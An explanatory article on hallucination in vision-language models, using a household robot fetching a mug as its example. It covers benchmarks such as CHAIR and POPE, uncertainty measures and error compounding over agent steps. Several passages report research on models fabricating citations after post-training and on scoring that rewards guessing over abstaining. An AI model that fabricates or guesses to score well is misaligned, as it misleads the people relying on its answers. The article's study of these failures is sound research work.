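# Hallucination in vision-language models and how it compounds over multi-step agent reasoning

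## How vision-language models produce answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and medical scans, operate computer screens and steer robots. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is false. For example, a caption may mention a dog that isn't in the photograph or call a red car blue. Researchers call a statement about the visual input a hallucination if the input does not support it. Grounding means that a statement depends on what the image shows.

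A wrong caption does little harm when a person reads it next to the picture, but it can do more when the model continues working from it. For example, an owner asks a household robot to fetch the white mug. The camera shows a dim kitchen shelf with a white mug at the right end and a grey bowl at the left. The model that controls the robot writes that the mug is at the left end, so the arm reaches left and the owner gets the bowl.

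### From image to sentence

An image encoder processes the camera picture first, usually by cutting it into small square patches and computing a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each patch. A small connecting network then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the same format that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many hallucination studies use, makes 576 visual tokens from every image, in a grid of 24 by 24. If the encoder loses the difference between a pale mug and a pale bowl, the language model cannot recover it unless the system takes another look, for example by zooming in.

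The language model reads the visual tokens and the tokens of the request as one sequence. Through a mechanism called attention, each position in the sequence collects weighted information from the positions before it, so the next word can depend on the patch with the mug, on the owner's request or on the words that the model has already written. Nothing fixes the proportions. At the end of the computation every token $w$ in the vocabulary has a score $z_w$, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities:

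$$P(y_t = w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_w/\tau)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $x$ for the text input and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer so far. The temperature $\tau$ is a setting that the operator chooses; a low value concentrates the probability on the top candidates. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

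$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot's model has written "The white mug is at the" and gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "left" 0.3. If "end of the shelf" follows with probability 0.9 either way, the true sentence, with "right", has probability 0.54 and the false one 0.27. In about three runs out of ten, the model samples "left". That word then becomes part of $y_{<t}$ like any other token, and every later factor in the product depends on it. The operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the model can still make the error because "left" may have the higher score on a darker picture.

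Neither formula includes a term for whether the text is true. Training raises the probability of text that resembles the training text for similar images. A sentence that mentions a mug can be probable because the picture shows one, or because kitchen shelves in the training data often had mugs on them.

The word "probabilistic" has two senses in this field. In the wide sense, it covers every model that samples from a distribution like the one above. In the narrow sense, it covers models that represent the image or the word itself as a distribution, such as a bell curve with a mean and a variance, rather than as a single point. A probabilistic embedding can give a blurred photograph a wider spread than a sharp one. Models like LLaVA-1.5 are probabilistic only in the wide sense. Their encoder turns a dim shelf and a well-lit shelf into different but equally definite vectors, so any uncertainty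 has to show in the output probabilities. Those probabilities also reflect choice of wording, since "mug" and "cup" split the probability when either word would do.

### Objects, attributes and relations

Most classifications of visual hallucination separate false objects, false attributes and false relations. If the robot's model reports a kettle on the shelf when there is none, the object is false. If it describes the mug as grey, the object is right but the attribute is wrong. If it puts the mug inside the bowl, the relation is wrong. The robot's actual mistake, "The white mug is at the left end", is hard to classify from the text alone. The sentence names a real object with its real colour and gets only the place wrong. But if the model produced it because it mistook the bowl for a mug, the underlying error concerns the identity and colour of the object on the left.

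*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) bases a benchmark of 2,170 question-image pairs on this division and adds two wider categories. Instruction-level hallucination includes going along with a user's misleading prompt or answering a question that the model should refuse. Knowledge-level hallucination means stating false facts about the world. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, hallucinated on 9.5% of the questions about whether something exists, compared with 27.8% for attributes and 27.0% for relations. A test that asks only about existence will therefore understate how often such a model hallucinates.

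### Failing to see and failing to know

A vision-language model can identify what a picture shows and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of wrong answers, only the first of which involves a visual hallucination in the strict sense. One model mistook the Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. Another correctly confirmed that a picture showed a Pale Tussock Moth but said the moth lived on the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Asia and Europe.

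To separate such cases at scale, Vo and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-3, Llama-3.2-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They first tested recognition by asking whether the picture showed the true entity and whether it showed each of three wrong ones of the same kind. The model had to answer all four questions correctly, which random yes-or-no guessing would do one time in sixteen. If the model passed but got the original factual question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question, such as "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?". A correct answer meant that the model had the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture. They counted a second wrong answer as an unknown fact.

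The study used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plant and animal species. Questions for which the model lacked the fact were usually the largest group, making up 50.7 to 63.8% of the species questions, depending on the model, and about 37% of the others. The model failed to recognise the entity in 6.4 to 26.4% of the species questions and 9.2 to 22.7% of the others. In another 13 to 21%, the model recognised the entity and had the fact, but answered correctly only when the question included the entity's name. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies of model internals, which attribute this gap to the network finishing recognition only after the layers that recall facts.

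These shares come from a deliberately hard set of questions. Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the four models could answer from a blank white image, and the best success rate on the rest was 34.9%. The recognition test is also lenient, because confirming a supplied name is easier than producing it, and a model can pass even if its internal representation of the moth is too coarse to support a question about habitat. The share of failures to know is therefore probably somewhat too high. Vo and colleagues call their labels operational, meaning that the labels record how a model behaved under certain tests, and warn against reading them as causes.

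Some evidence suggests, though, that the distinction between failing to recognise an entity and answering wrongly after recognising it corresponds to something inside the models. Vo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states from before the first word of the answer. States at the position of the image best predicted failed recognition, while states at the end of the prompt were much better for predicting whether the model would answer correctly after recognising the entity. The robot's error is almost certainly a failure of recognition, since any current model can explain the difference between a mug and a bowl.

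### CHAIR and POPE

Two measures have dominated research on false objects. Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018 for image captions. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of what the picture contains:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{number of mentioned objects}}$$

If a caption mentions a cup, a bowl, a spoon and a vase, and only the vase is missing from the picture, its CHAIR score is 0.25. A second version of the metric measures the share of sentences that mention at least one absent object. The lists of objects in each picture usually come from MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs whose annotators marked 80 classes of object. Kettles are not among the 80, so CHAIR does not penalize a caption for inventing one. It also does not penalize a caption for calling a white mug grey or putting a mug in the wrong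 place. Because CHAIR ignores what a caption leaves out, a model can improve its score by mentioning less.

POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues published in 2023, replaces free description with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a cup in the image?". According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), POPE usually uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three of which have the answer yes. The other three ask about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways. The random version picks absent objects at random, the popular version picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the collection, and the adversarial version picks those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture.

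The choice of absent object makes a large difference. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, wrongly answered yes to 60 of the 1,500 random questions, 229 of the popular ones and 361 of the adversarial ones. Only the plausibility of the absent object changed between the sets, not the pictures, which is good evidence that the model's answers depend partly on how likely an object is to appear in a scene. Some of the 361 answers were probably correct, because adversarial questions ask about objects that are likely to be in the background and that annotators may have overlooked. But Neuhaus and Hein, who had two people relabel all the pictures, found wrong or doubtful labels for only 9.5% of these questions, around 140. Even if the model had answered yes to all of those, more than 200 false answers would remain.

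The "yes" labels are worse, with 9.3% wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous. On the original labels, all 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested score within 4.4 points of each other on F1, POPE's main metric, which combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the present objects it finds. Correcting the labels changes the ranking, and InternVL2.5-26B drops from first place to tenth. The small differences on POPE that papers on new methods often report are therefore not very reliable. After the correction, many models also score above 90% on both present and absent objects, so POPE can measure little further improvement. *DASH* (2025) offers a harder replacement, using images that had already led several models to give false answers. Two people checked that the object was absent from each image.

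POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present, one object at a time. It does not test what the model writes in free text, and better labels would not change that. The robot's model could correctly confirm that the shelf holds a cup and a bowl and get a perfect score, and the robot could still fetch the bowl instead of the cup.

### Rates for leading models

A limited search found no visual-hallucination rate for the strongest models of late 2026. The developers' own documents report related tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the vision tests check whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that contain images, and the hallucination tests use ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to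 "hallucinate inputs". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests on an earlier model, the term covers inventing the content of an attachment the user never attached, or claiming a tool the model does not have. Misreading an image the user did provide is a different error. A June 2026 commentary on Claude Fable 5, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, says that "neither one is all that good", but this is an opinion about general skill, not a hallucination rate.

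The nearest figures, from Zhou and colleagues in August 2026, cover older models. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination. The overall column includes the instruction and knowledge questions.

| Model | Overall | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
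| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7 | 14.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 47.3 | 21.5 | 41.6 | 35.5 |

Surprisingly, a 7-billion-parameter open model is level with GPT-5.2, and ahead of it on existence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training for complex reasoning can weaken grounding, since longer explanations leave more room for unsupported claims. The way hallucination is measured may also explain part of the result. They note that a coarse rate per answer penalises wordy models such as Gemini, and that when they split answers into single claims, Gemini no longer looked much more prone to fabrication than GPT. The questions are also hard by design, so the 27.7% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5.2 gets everyday photographs wrong. The table supports the weaker conclusion that greater general ability had not brought visual hallucination close to zero by the generation of GPT-5.2.

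### The agent loop

The robot does more than answer one question. It is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, reasoning, acting and writing to memory. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the loop as a set of equations. The agent cannot observe the true state of the world $s_t$, so it works from a belief state $b_t$, its current picture of the situation. From this belief and the goal $g$ it makes a plan, and from the plan an action:

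$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$$

The action changes the world to $s_{t+1}$ and brings a reward $r_t$, which is any signal of success or failure. The agent then makes a new observation and stores it in its memory $m$:

$$o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Last, it updates its belief to $b_{t+1}$, which depends on the old belief, the updated memory, the action, the reward and the new observation.

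The robot's false sentence about the left end of the shelf becomes part of its belief $b_t$. The robot plans to reach left, then closes its gripper on the bowl. In the observation equation, the new observation depends on the old belief $b_t$ as well as the new state of the world, so the model may describe the bowl as a mug because its context already mentions one there. The entry "white mug, left end of shelf" is then saved to memory, where the robot could use it the next time someone asks for coffee.

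Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by where in the loop they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation, or communication between agents. They use the word very broadly, to include even a badly ordered plan, which is a mistake but contains no claim about what the camera shows. Their equations describe how such systems work but don't measure how often a false observation survives the update. The update also uses the reward and the latest observation, so the robot could discover its error about the bowl through a complaint from its owner or a better look at what it is holding.

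## Measuring uncertainty about words and about objects

The robot could still avoid fetching the bowl if its software measured the model's uncertainty about the mug and had the robot look again when that uncertainty was high. The model's output probabilities, the obvious source for this measure, mix uncertainty about which object is on the shelf with uncertainty about which word to use for it.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

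Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. In the notation of the previous section, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P(w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \,\ln P(w \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. Suppose the robot's model is about to name an object on the shelf and gives "mug" a probability of 0.45, "cup" 0.40 and "bowl" 0.15. Then

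$$H = -(0.45\ln 0.45 + 0.40\ln 0.40 + 0.15\ln 0.15) \approx 1.01 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum for three words is 1.10, so the model looks almost clueless. But an owner who wants coffee doesn't care whether the robot says "mug" or "cup". If we merge the two words, the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.15, and the entropy falls to 0.42. The missing 0.59 nats were uncertainty about wording. A standard identity splits the total exactly:

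$$H(\text{word}) = H(\text{object}) + \sum_k P(C_k)\, H(\text{word} \mid C_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is a group of words with the same meaning. The last term is never negative, so the model's uncertainty about the word is always at least as large as its uncertainty about the object.

Semantic entropy applies this merging to whole answers. In the version that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, the software samples several answers to the same question, often ten. A second language model then checks each pair of answers, and two answers join the same cluster if each implies the other. The entropy is taken over the clusters:

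$$SE = -\sum_{k} \hat p(C_k)\,\ln \hat p(C_k)$$

The developer estimates $\hat p(C_k)$ from the probabilities of the sampled answers or, if those aren't available, from the share of samples in each cluster. The result depends on how strictly the second model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. "It is a mug" implies "it is a cup", but not the reverse, so a strict model would put them in separate clusters. A variant called kernel language entropy (KLE) instead treats two answers as partly similar when only one implies the other.

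The robot needs a measure of uncertainty about each object, which neither token entropy nor semantic entropy quite provides. Token entropy measures uncertainty at one position in the text, and semantic entropy measures it for one answer, but "The white mug is at the left end" makes claims about identity, colour and place. An object-level measure would have to combine everything the model might say about the mug, which is the purpose of a per-object score in a robot's memory. Both entropies are also conditioned on the existing context, so they miss uncertainty inherited from earlier steps.

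### Confident hallucinations

Suppose the picture of the bowl is darker, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.97 to "mug", 0.02 to "bowl" and 0.01 to "cup". Token entropy is 0.15 nats, and merging the synonyms "mug" and "cup" lowers it to 0.10. Sampling more answers hardly helps, because about four in five batches of ten answers would not contain the word "bowl". Both measures indicate high confidence even though there is no mug in the picture.

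Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL, using ambiguous images from the VILP dataset. They kept only the questions the model answered wrongly. To measure how definite the model's reading of each image was, they passed each visual token through the layer that normally scores words, then averaged the entropies of the resulting probability distributions over the vocabulary. Semantic entropy was high only where this visual entropy was high. Where visual entropy was low, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, in one example calling a bag a "pouch" every time.

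They then altered the images slightly, without changing their meaning, and pooled the answers. The answers for the bag were now "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", and semantic entropy rose for the visually confident errors as well. This part of the study included only wrong answers, so it can't show whether the same alterations would leave right answers unchanged, which a useful detector also requires. Ta and colleagues tested their full method on five models and five datasets, and report that it gives more reliable uncertainty estimates than earlier methods. The method still depends on some slightly altered version of the image changing the answer, and a model that expects a kettle on every kitchen shelf may report one no matter how the software blurs or crops the image.

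Rewording the question also makes answers vary, but often for reasons unrelated to the image. Ta and colleagues combined several rewordings with several altered images and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common rewording in a group accounted for 54.3% of the group's answers on average, and the most common image for 38.8%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the phrasing of the question rather than from difficulty interpreting the image.

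An unclear image doesn't reliably make a model cautious either. Vo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which vision-language models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when the prompt asked about quality. The models went on to give inaccurate diagnoses.

### Attention and internal states

Another approach is to look at how the model used the picture. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes measuring how widely attention spreads over the image while the model writes a claim $c$:

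$$u_{\text{attn}}(c) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \bar A_j \ln \bar A_j$$

Here $\bar A_j$ is the average share of attention that the words of the claim give to visual token $j$, out of $M$ visual tokens. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, even attention gives a score of 6.36 nats, while attention shared equally by nine neighbouring tokens gives 2.20. The idea is that a claim about a mug should rest on the patches that show the mug, so widely spread attention suggests that no specific part of the image supports the claim.

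That inference is weak in both directions. Attention should be spread out when a claim describes the whole picture, as in "The kitchen is dim." And attention may be concentrated on the bowl even when the model mistakes it for a mug. The spread also doesn't measure how much attention goes to text instead of the image, since the formula only describes how attention is distributed across the image.

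Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, trained a detector that combines several internal signals from a vision-language model. The signals, recorded as the model answers, are each token's log-probability, entropy and hidden state (the vector that a middle layer computes for it), along with the patch vectors from the image encoder. A small network compresses each signal into 64 numbers, then converts a weighted sum of the results into a probability that the answer is a hallucination. The vision-language model stays unchanged and has to run only once.

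The detector learns from labelled examples. To produce the labels, Tong and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compare each answer with the image and a reference answer. Contradictions and unsupported details counted as hallucinations. When people checked 100 answers from each of four datasets, they agreed with 95 to 99% of the labels.

The usual metric for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. FaithSCAN scored 0.83 on Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to HaloQuest, a dataset that includes questions with false premises. Token entropy scored 0.57 and semantic entropy 0.61. FaithSCAN beat both in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

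However, it was the best method overall in only three of the nine. On ordinary questions about photographs, it scored 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-8B, while a simpler method called P(true) scored 0.78. P(true) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. P(true) was also faster in Tong and colleagues' timings for that model, taking about 1,170 seconds per 100 questions compared with 1,740.

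FaithSCAN also transfers poorly. After training on HalLoc-VQA, which covers false objects and misread scenes, it scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on HaloQuest, depending on the model, which is no better than chance and sometimes worse. Training on all the datasets together gave scores of 0.64 to 0.80. The detector seems to learn patterns specific to particular kinds of error in a particular model, so a developer would need examples of the errors the robot is likely to make.

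### Embeddings that are distributions

The probabilistic embeddings from the previous section offer another source of uncertainty scores. ProbVLM, which Uddeshya Upadhyay and colleagues published in 2023, adds them to an existing model such as CLIP, which matches images with captions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a single point in a shared space, and matching pairs should lie close together. ProbVLM leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small add-on network that replaces each coordinate $z$ of the point with a distribution:

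$$p(z) = \frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)} \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|z-\mu|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The network predicts the centre $\mu$, the width $\alpha$ and the shape $\beta$ for each input. With $\beta = 2$ the distribution is the ordinary bell curve, and smaller values give more weight to points far from the centre. Training rewards distributions that make the original point likely and that overlap for an image and its caption. The caption "a white object on a shelf" fits thousands of photographs, so its distribution should be wider than the one for a caption that mentions a chipped white mug beside a grey bowl.

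Later work builds the distributions in from the start. In ProLIP, by Sanghyuk Chun and colleagues (2024), an extra token in the encoder produces the uncertainty estimate, and training teaches the model that a vague description should cover more specific ones. The model therefore assigns more uncertainty to short captions than to long ones.

These models match pictures with text rather than write sentences. A wide distribution means that many captions could fit the picture, or that many pictures could fit the caption. This is a useful warning when a photograph is dim, but it can't show that the sentence "The white mug is at the left end" is false. The uncertainty is also lost if a developer gives the language model only the centres of the distributions.

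### Twelve models compared

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compares the methods that need no extra training. It tests them on twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using five benchmarks that range from multiple-choice science questions to requests for long descriptions. The study counts any wrong answer as bad, not only hallucinations.

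The table gives AUROC by expected answer length, averaged over the models. It also gives the number of model runs per question.

| Method | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
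| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| KLE, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Token entropy does almost as well as KLE on short answers and takes far less computation. It is nearly useless on long answers, which contain many uncertain tokens unrelated to whether the answer is right. Semantic entropy works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, leaving little disagreement to measure. Asking the model for its confidence also works badly, because 80.7% of the readable replies gave the highest possible value.

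The mug example shows the effect of temperature. A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 become about 0.76, 0.24 and 0.00001. The token entropy is still 0.55 nats, but practically all of it now comes from the choice between "mug" and "cup", and the bowl contributes almost nothing. Operators often choose a low temperature to make answers more stable, so Seifi and colleagues recommend a separate run at temperature 1 just to measure uncertainty.

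Larger models were better at judging their own answers. The AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion, while KLE stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. The comparison excludes the strongest closed models because several of the methods need access to token probabilities. It's plausible that self-judgement would work at least as well for them, but the study didn't test this.

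Seifi and colleagues also combined the methods. They used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones, and flagged every question that the model answered with "UNKNOWN" when a separate prompt allowed that reply. The combination reached 0.79 overall and required three runs.

Even that falls well short of what a robot needs. Suppose a system can decline questions but must keep its error rate at or below 20% on those it answers. For long answers, the best single method let it answer 36% of the questions. The models got 55.6% of all the long-answer questions right, so a perfect ranking would have allowed $0.556/0.8$, or about 70%. The difference comes from confidently wrong answers, the problem that Ta and colleagues found, and adjusting the threshold can't close the gap.

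### Hallucinations and hard questions

A high uncertainty score doesn't show what the model is uncertain about. A model may correctly recognise a Pale Tussock Moth but spread its probability over three continents when asked where the moth lives. Token entropy and semantic entropy will both correctly flag the answer as uncertain, but it contains no visual hallucination. They may also flag a correct answer that the model reached with difficulty. Much of the success in the comparison by Seifi and colleagues could come from questions like the one about the moth, since their labels only mark answers as right or wrong.

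The FaithSCAN results are consistent with this. Tong and colleagues labelled answers by whether the image and reference answer supported them, and token entropy did much worse there, scoring between 0.44 and 0.69. It scored lowest with LLaVA-NeXT on HaloQuest, which asks, for example, about the colour of a girl's earrings when she isn't wearing any. Naming a colour is easy, so a model that accepts the false premise can answer with low entropy. The two studies also differ in answer length and models, so the drop isn't entirely due to the labels.

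Signals from the visual side, like the image-position states that Vo and colleagues used to predict failed recognition, come closer to separating the cases. Tong and colleagues found that adding patch vectors helped most on POPE and little on more complex questions. Ta and colleagues also test for visual uncertainty specifically, by altering the picture while keeping the question fixed. All of these signals depend on uncertainty or some learned trace of error inside the model. If the encoder has turned a bowl into a clean representation of a mug, there may be no such trace, and the software has to get new evidence. Some systems therefore use entropy to trigger another look.

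### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers train and score models makes them less likely to learn to say "I can't tell", even if these signals can identify at least some bad answers.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose the collection contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier by treating statements above a certain probability as valid, and prove that

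$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it misclassifies statements in an even mix of valid ones and random errors. $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements. $\delta$ measures a weak form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. Birthdays have no pattern to learn, and each has 364 possible wrong dates, so the classifier fails and the bound is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

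The second part explains why later training doesn't fix this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that has any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten popular benchmarks gives any credit for abstaining, and that credit is partial. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older benchmarks. POPE also gives no credit for saying that the shelf is too dark to tell.

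Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. When the robot's model gave "right" a probability of 0.6, guessing would have been the best choice under ordinary scoring. With $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain.

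The model can follow this rule only if it has a usable estimate of $p$. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report showing that the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning. Training a model to be helpful can therefore make the probabilities that entropy measures use less reliable.

A 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that subtracted a point for each error. All four models showed the same pattern. A company that chooses models by accuracy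 would therefore reject a method that prevents errors. The experiment doesn't show that choosing models by accuracy caused the errors, because nobody trained a model under different scoring.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate them experimentally. To help separate them, he put 900 questions to twelve open text models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, and asking for sources raised the rate sharply only in the post-trained models. That fits the incentive account, but the increase didn't concentrate, as he had predicted, on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. He notes that post-trained models may instead be better at following an instruction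 to provide citations.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used reinforcement learning to reward models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. So incentives can change how often a model guesses, though they may not be the only reason it guesses.

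Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. In their view, a language model has to continue the text and has no internal access to what it knows, so "I don't know" is just a phrase it learns to produce in certain contexts. They point to their own system, which checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those that fail. They report that it let no false answers through.

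Their premise is too strong, because if models contained no information about their own errors, P(true) could not reach 0.75 in the larger models that Seifi and colleagues tested, and trained detectors could not beat chance. Whether "I can't tell" reflects self-knowledge or a learned pattern also doesn't matter much to the robot's owner, as long as it appears at the right times. But the objection does identify a real limit, since rewarding abstention can't help with an error that leaves no signal. An external check can help with such errors, but no database lists what is on a particular kitchen shelf at a given moment.

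The theory may not fully apply to pictures. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, from which the pretraining argument grew, a fact is a statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. Whether a mug is on the left depends on the photograph in front of the model. The 2025 version can handle this by treating the image as part of the prompt, but the birthday argument still doesn't apply neatly, because models can learn visual patterns that let them correctly answer most simple questions about photographs they have never seen. Unlike the moth's habitat, which resembles a birthday, the misplaced mug looks more like a case of what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that fails to represent a pattern that does exist. Better scoring would teach such a model to abstain only if it could detect that its view of the shelf was poor.

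## The arithmetic of errors over many steps

If the robot's model neither abstains nor looks again, the words "left end" stay in its context and the next steps build on them. A short formula, often used to argue against language models in general, predicts that such a failure is almost certain in a long enough task.

### LeCun's formula

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took part in a debate with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" is the technical term for writing one token at a time. Suppose every token has a probability $e$ of making the answer wrong. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is then

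$$P(\text{right}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.02$ per token, the chance that all $n$ tokens are correct, $(1-e)^n$, is 0.36 for 50 tokens and 0.13 for 100. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun and points out that this chance halves roughly every $\ln 2/e$ tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%.

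The formula assumes that errors are independent, so token 40 is as risky as token 4 whatever the model wrote in between. It also assumes that errors can't be undone, so a single one ruins the answer. Tokens are an odd unit to count, because most of them can't make a sentence false. In "The white mug is at the left end of the shelf", nearly all the risk comes from "white", "mug" and "left". It makes more sense to count steps, where a step is one observation, statement or action.

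Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and draw a much more cheerful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for $t$ gives the longest task the model can manage:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For even odds of success, $p = 0.98$ allows about 34 steps, 0.99 allows about 69 and 0.999 allows about 693. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely change the score on a test of single questions, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible at the same odds. Whether an agent can complete a long task therefore depends on how small $e$ is and on whether the two assumptions hold.

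### Repairing a false context

The second assumption is the easier one to drop. Say that the robot's context is either sound or false. In a sound context, each step introduces a false statement with probability $e$. In a false context, each step repairs it with probability $r$, perhaps because the robot takes a closer look at the shelf. Let $s_n$ now be the chance that the context is sound after $n$ steps. Either it was sound before and no error occurred, or it was false and the robot repaired it:

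$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + r\,(1-s_{n-1}) = r + (1-e-r)\,s_{n-1}$$

This sequence settles at the value that reproduces itself, $s^* = r/(e+r)$. Each step multiplies the distance from $s^*$ by $1-e-r$. The robot starts with a sound context, at a distance of $1 - s^* = e/(e+r)$, so

$$s_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $r = 0$ this is LeCun's formula again. The table uses $e = 0.02$ throughout.

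| Steps | Never erred | Sound, $r = 0.005$ | Sound, $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.83 |

Any repair at all stops the slide towards zero, but a weak one leaves the context false most of the time.

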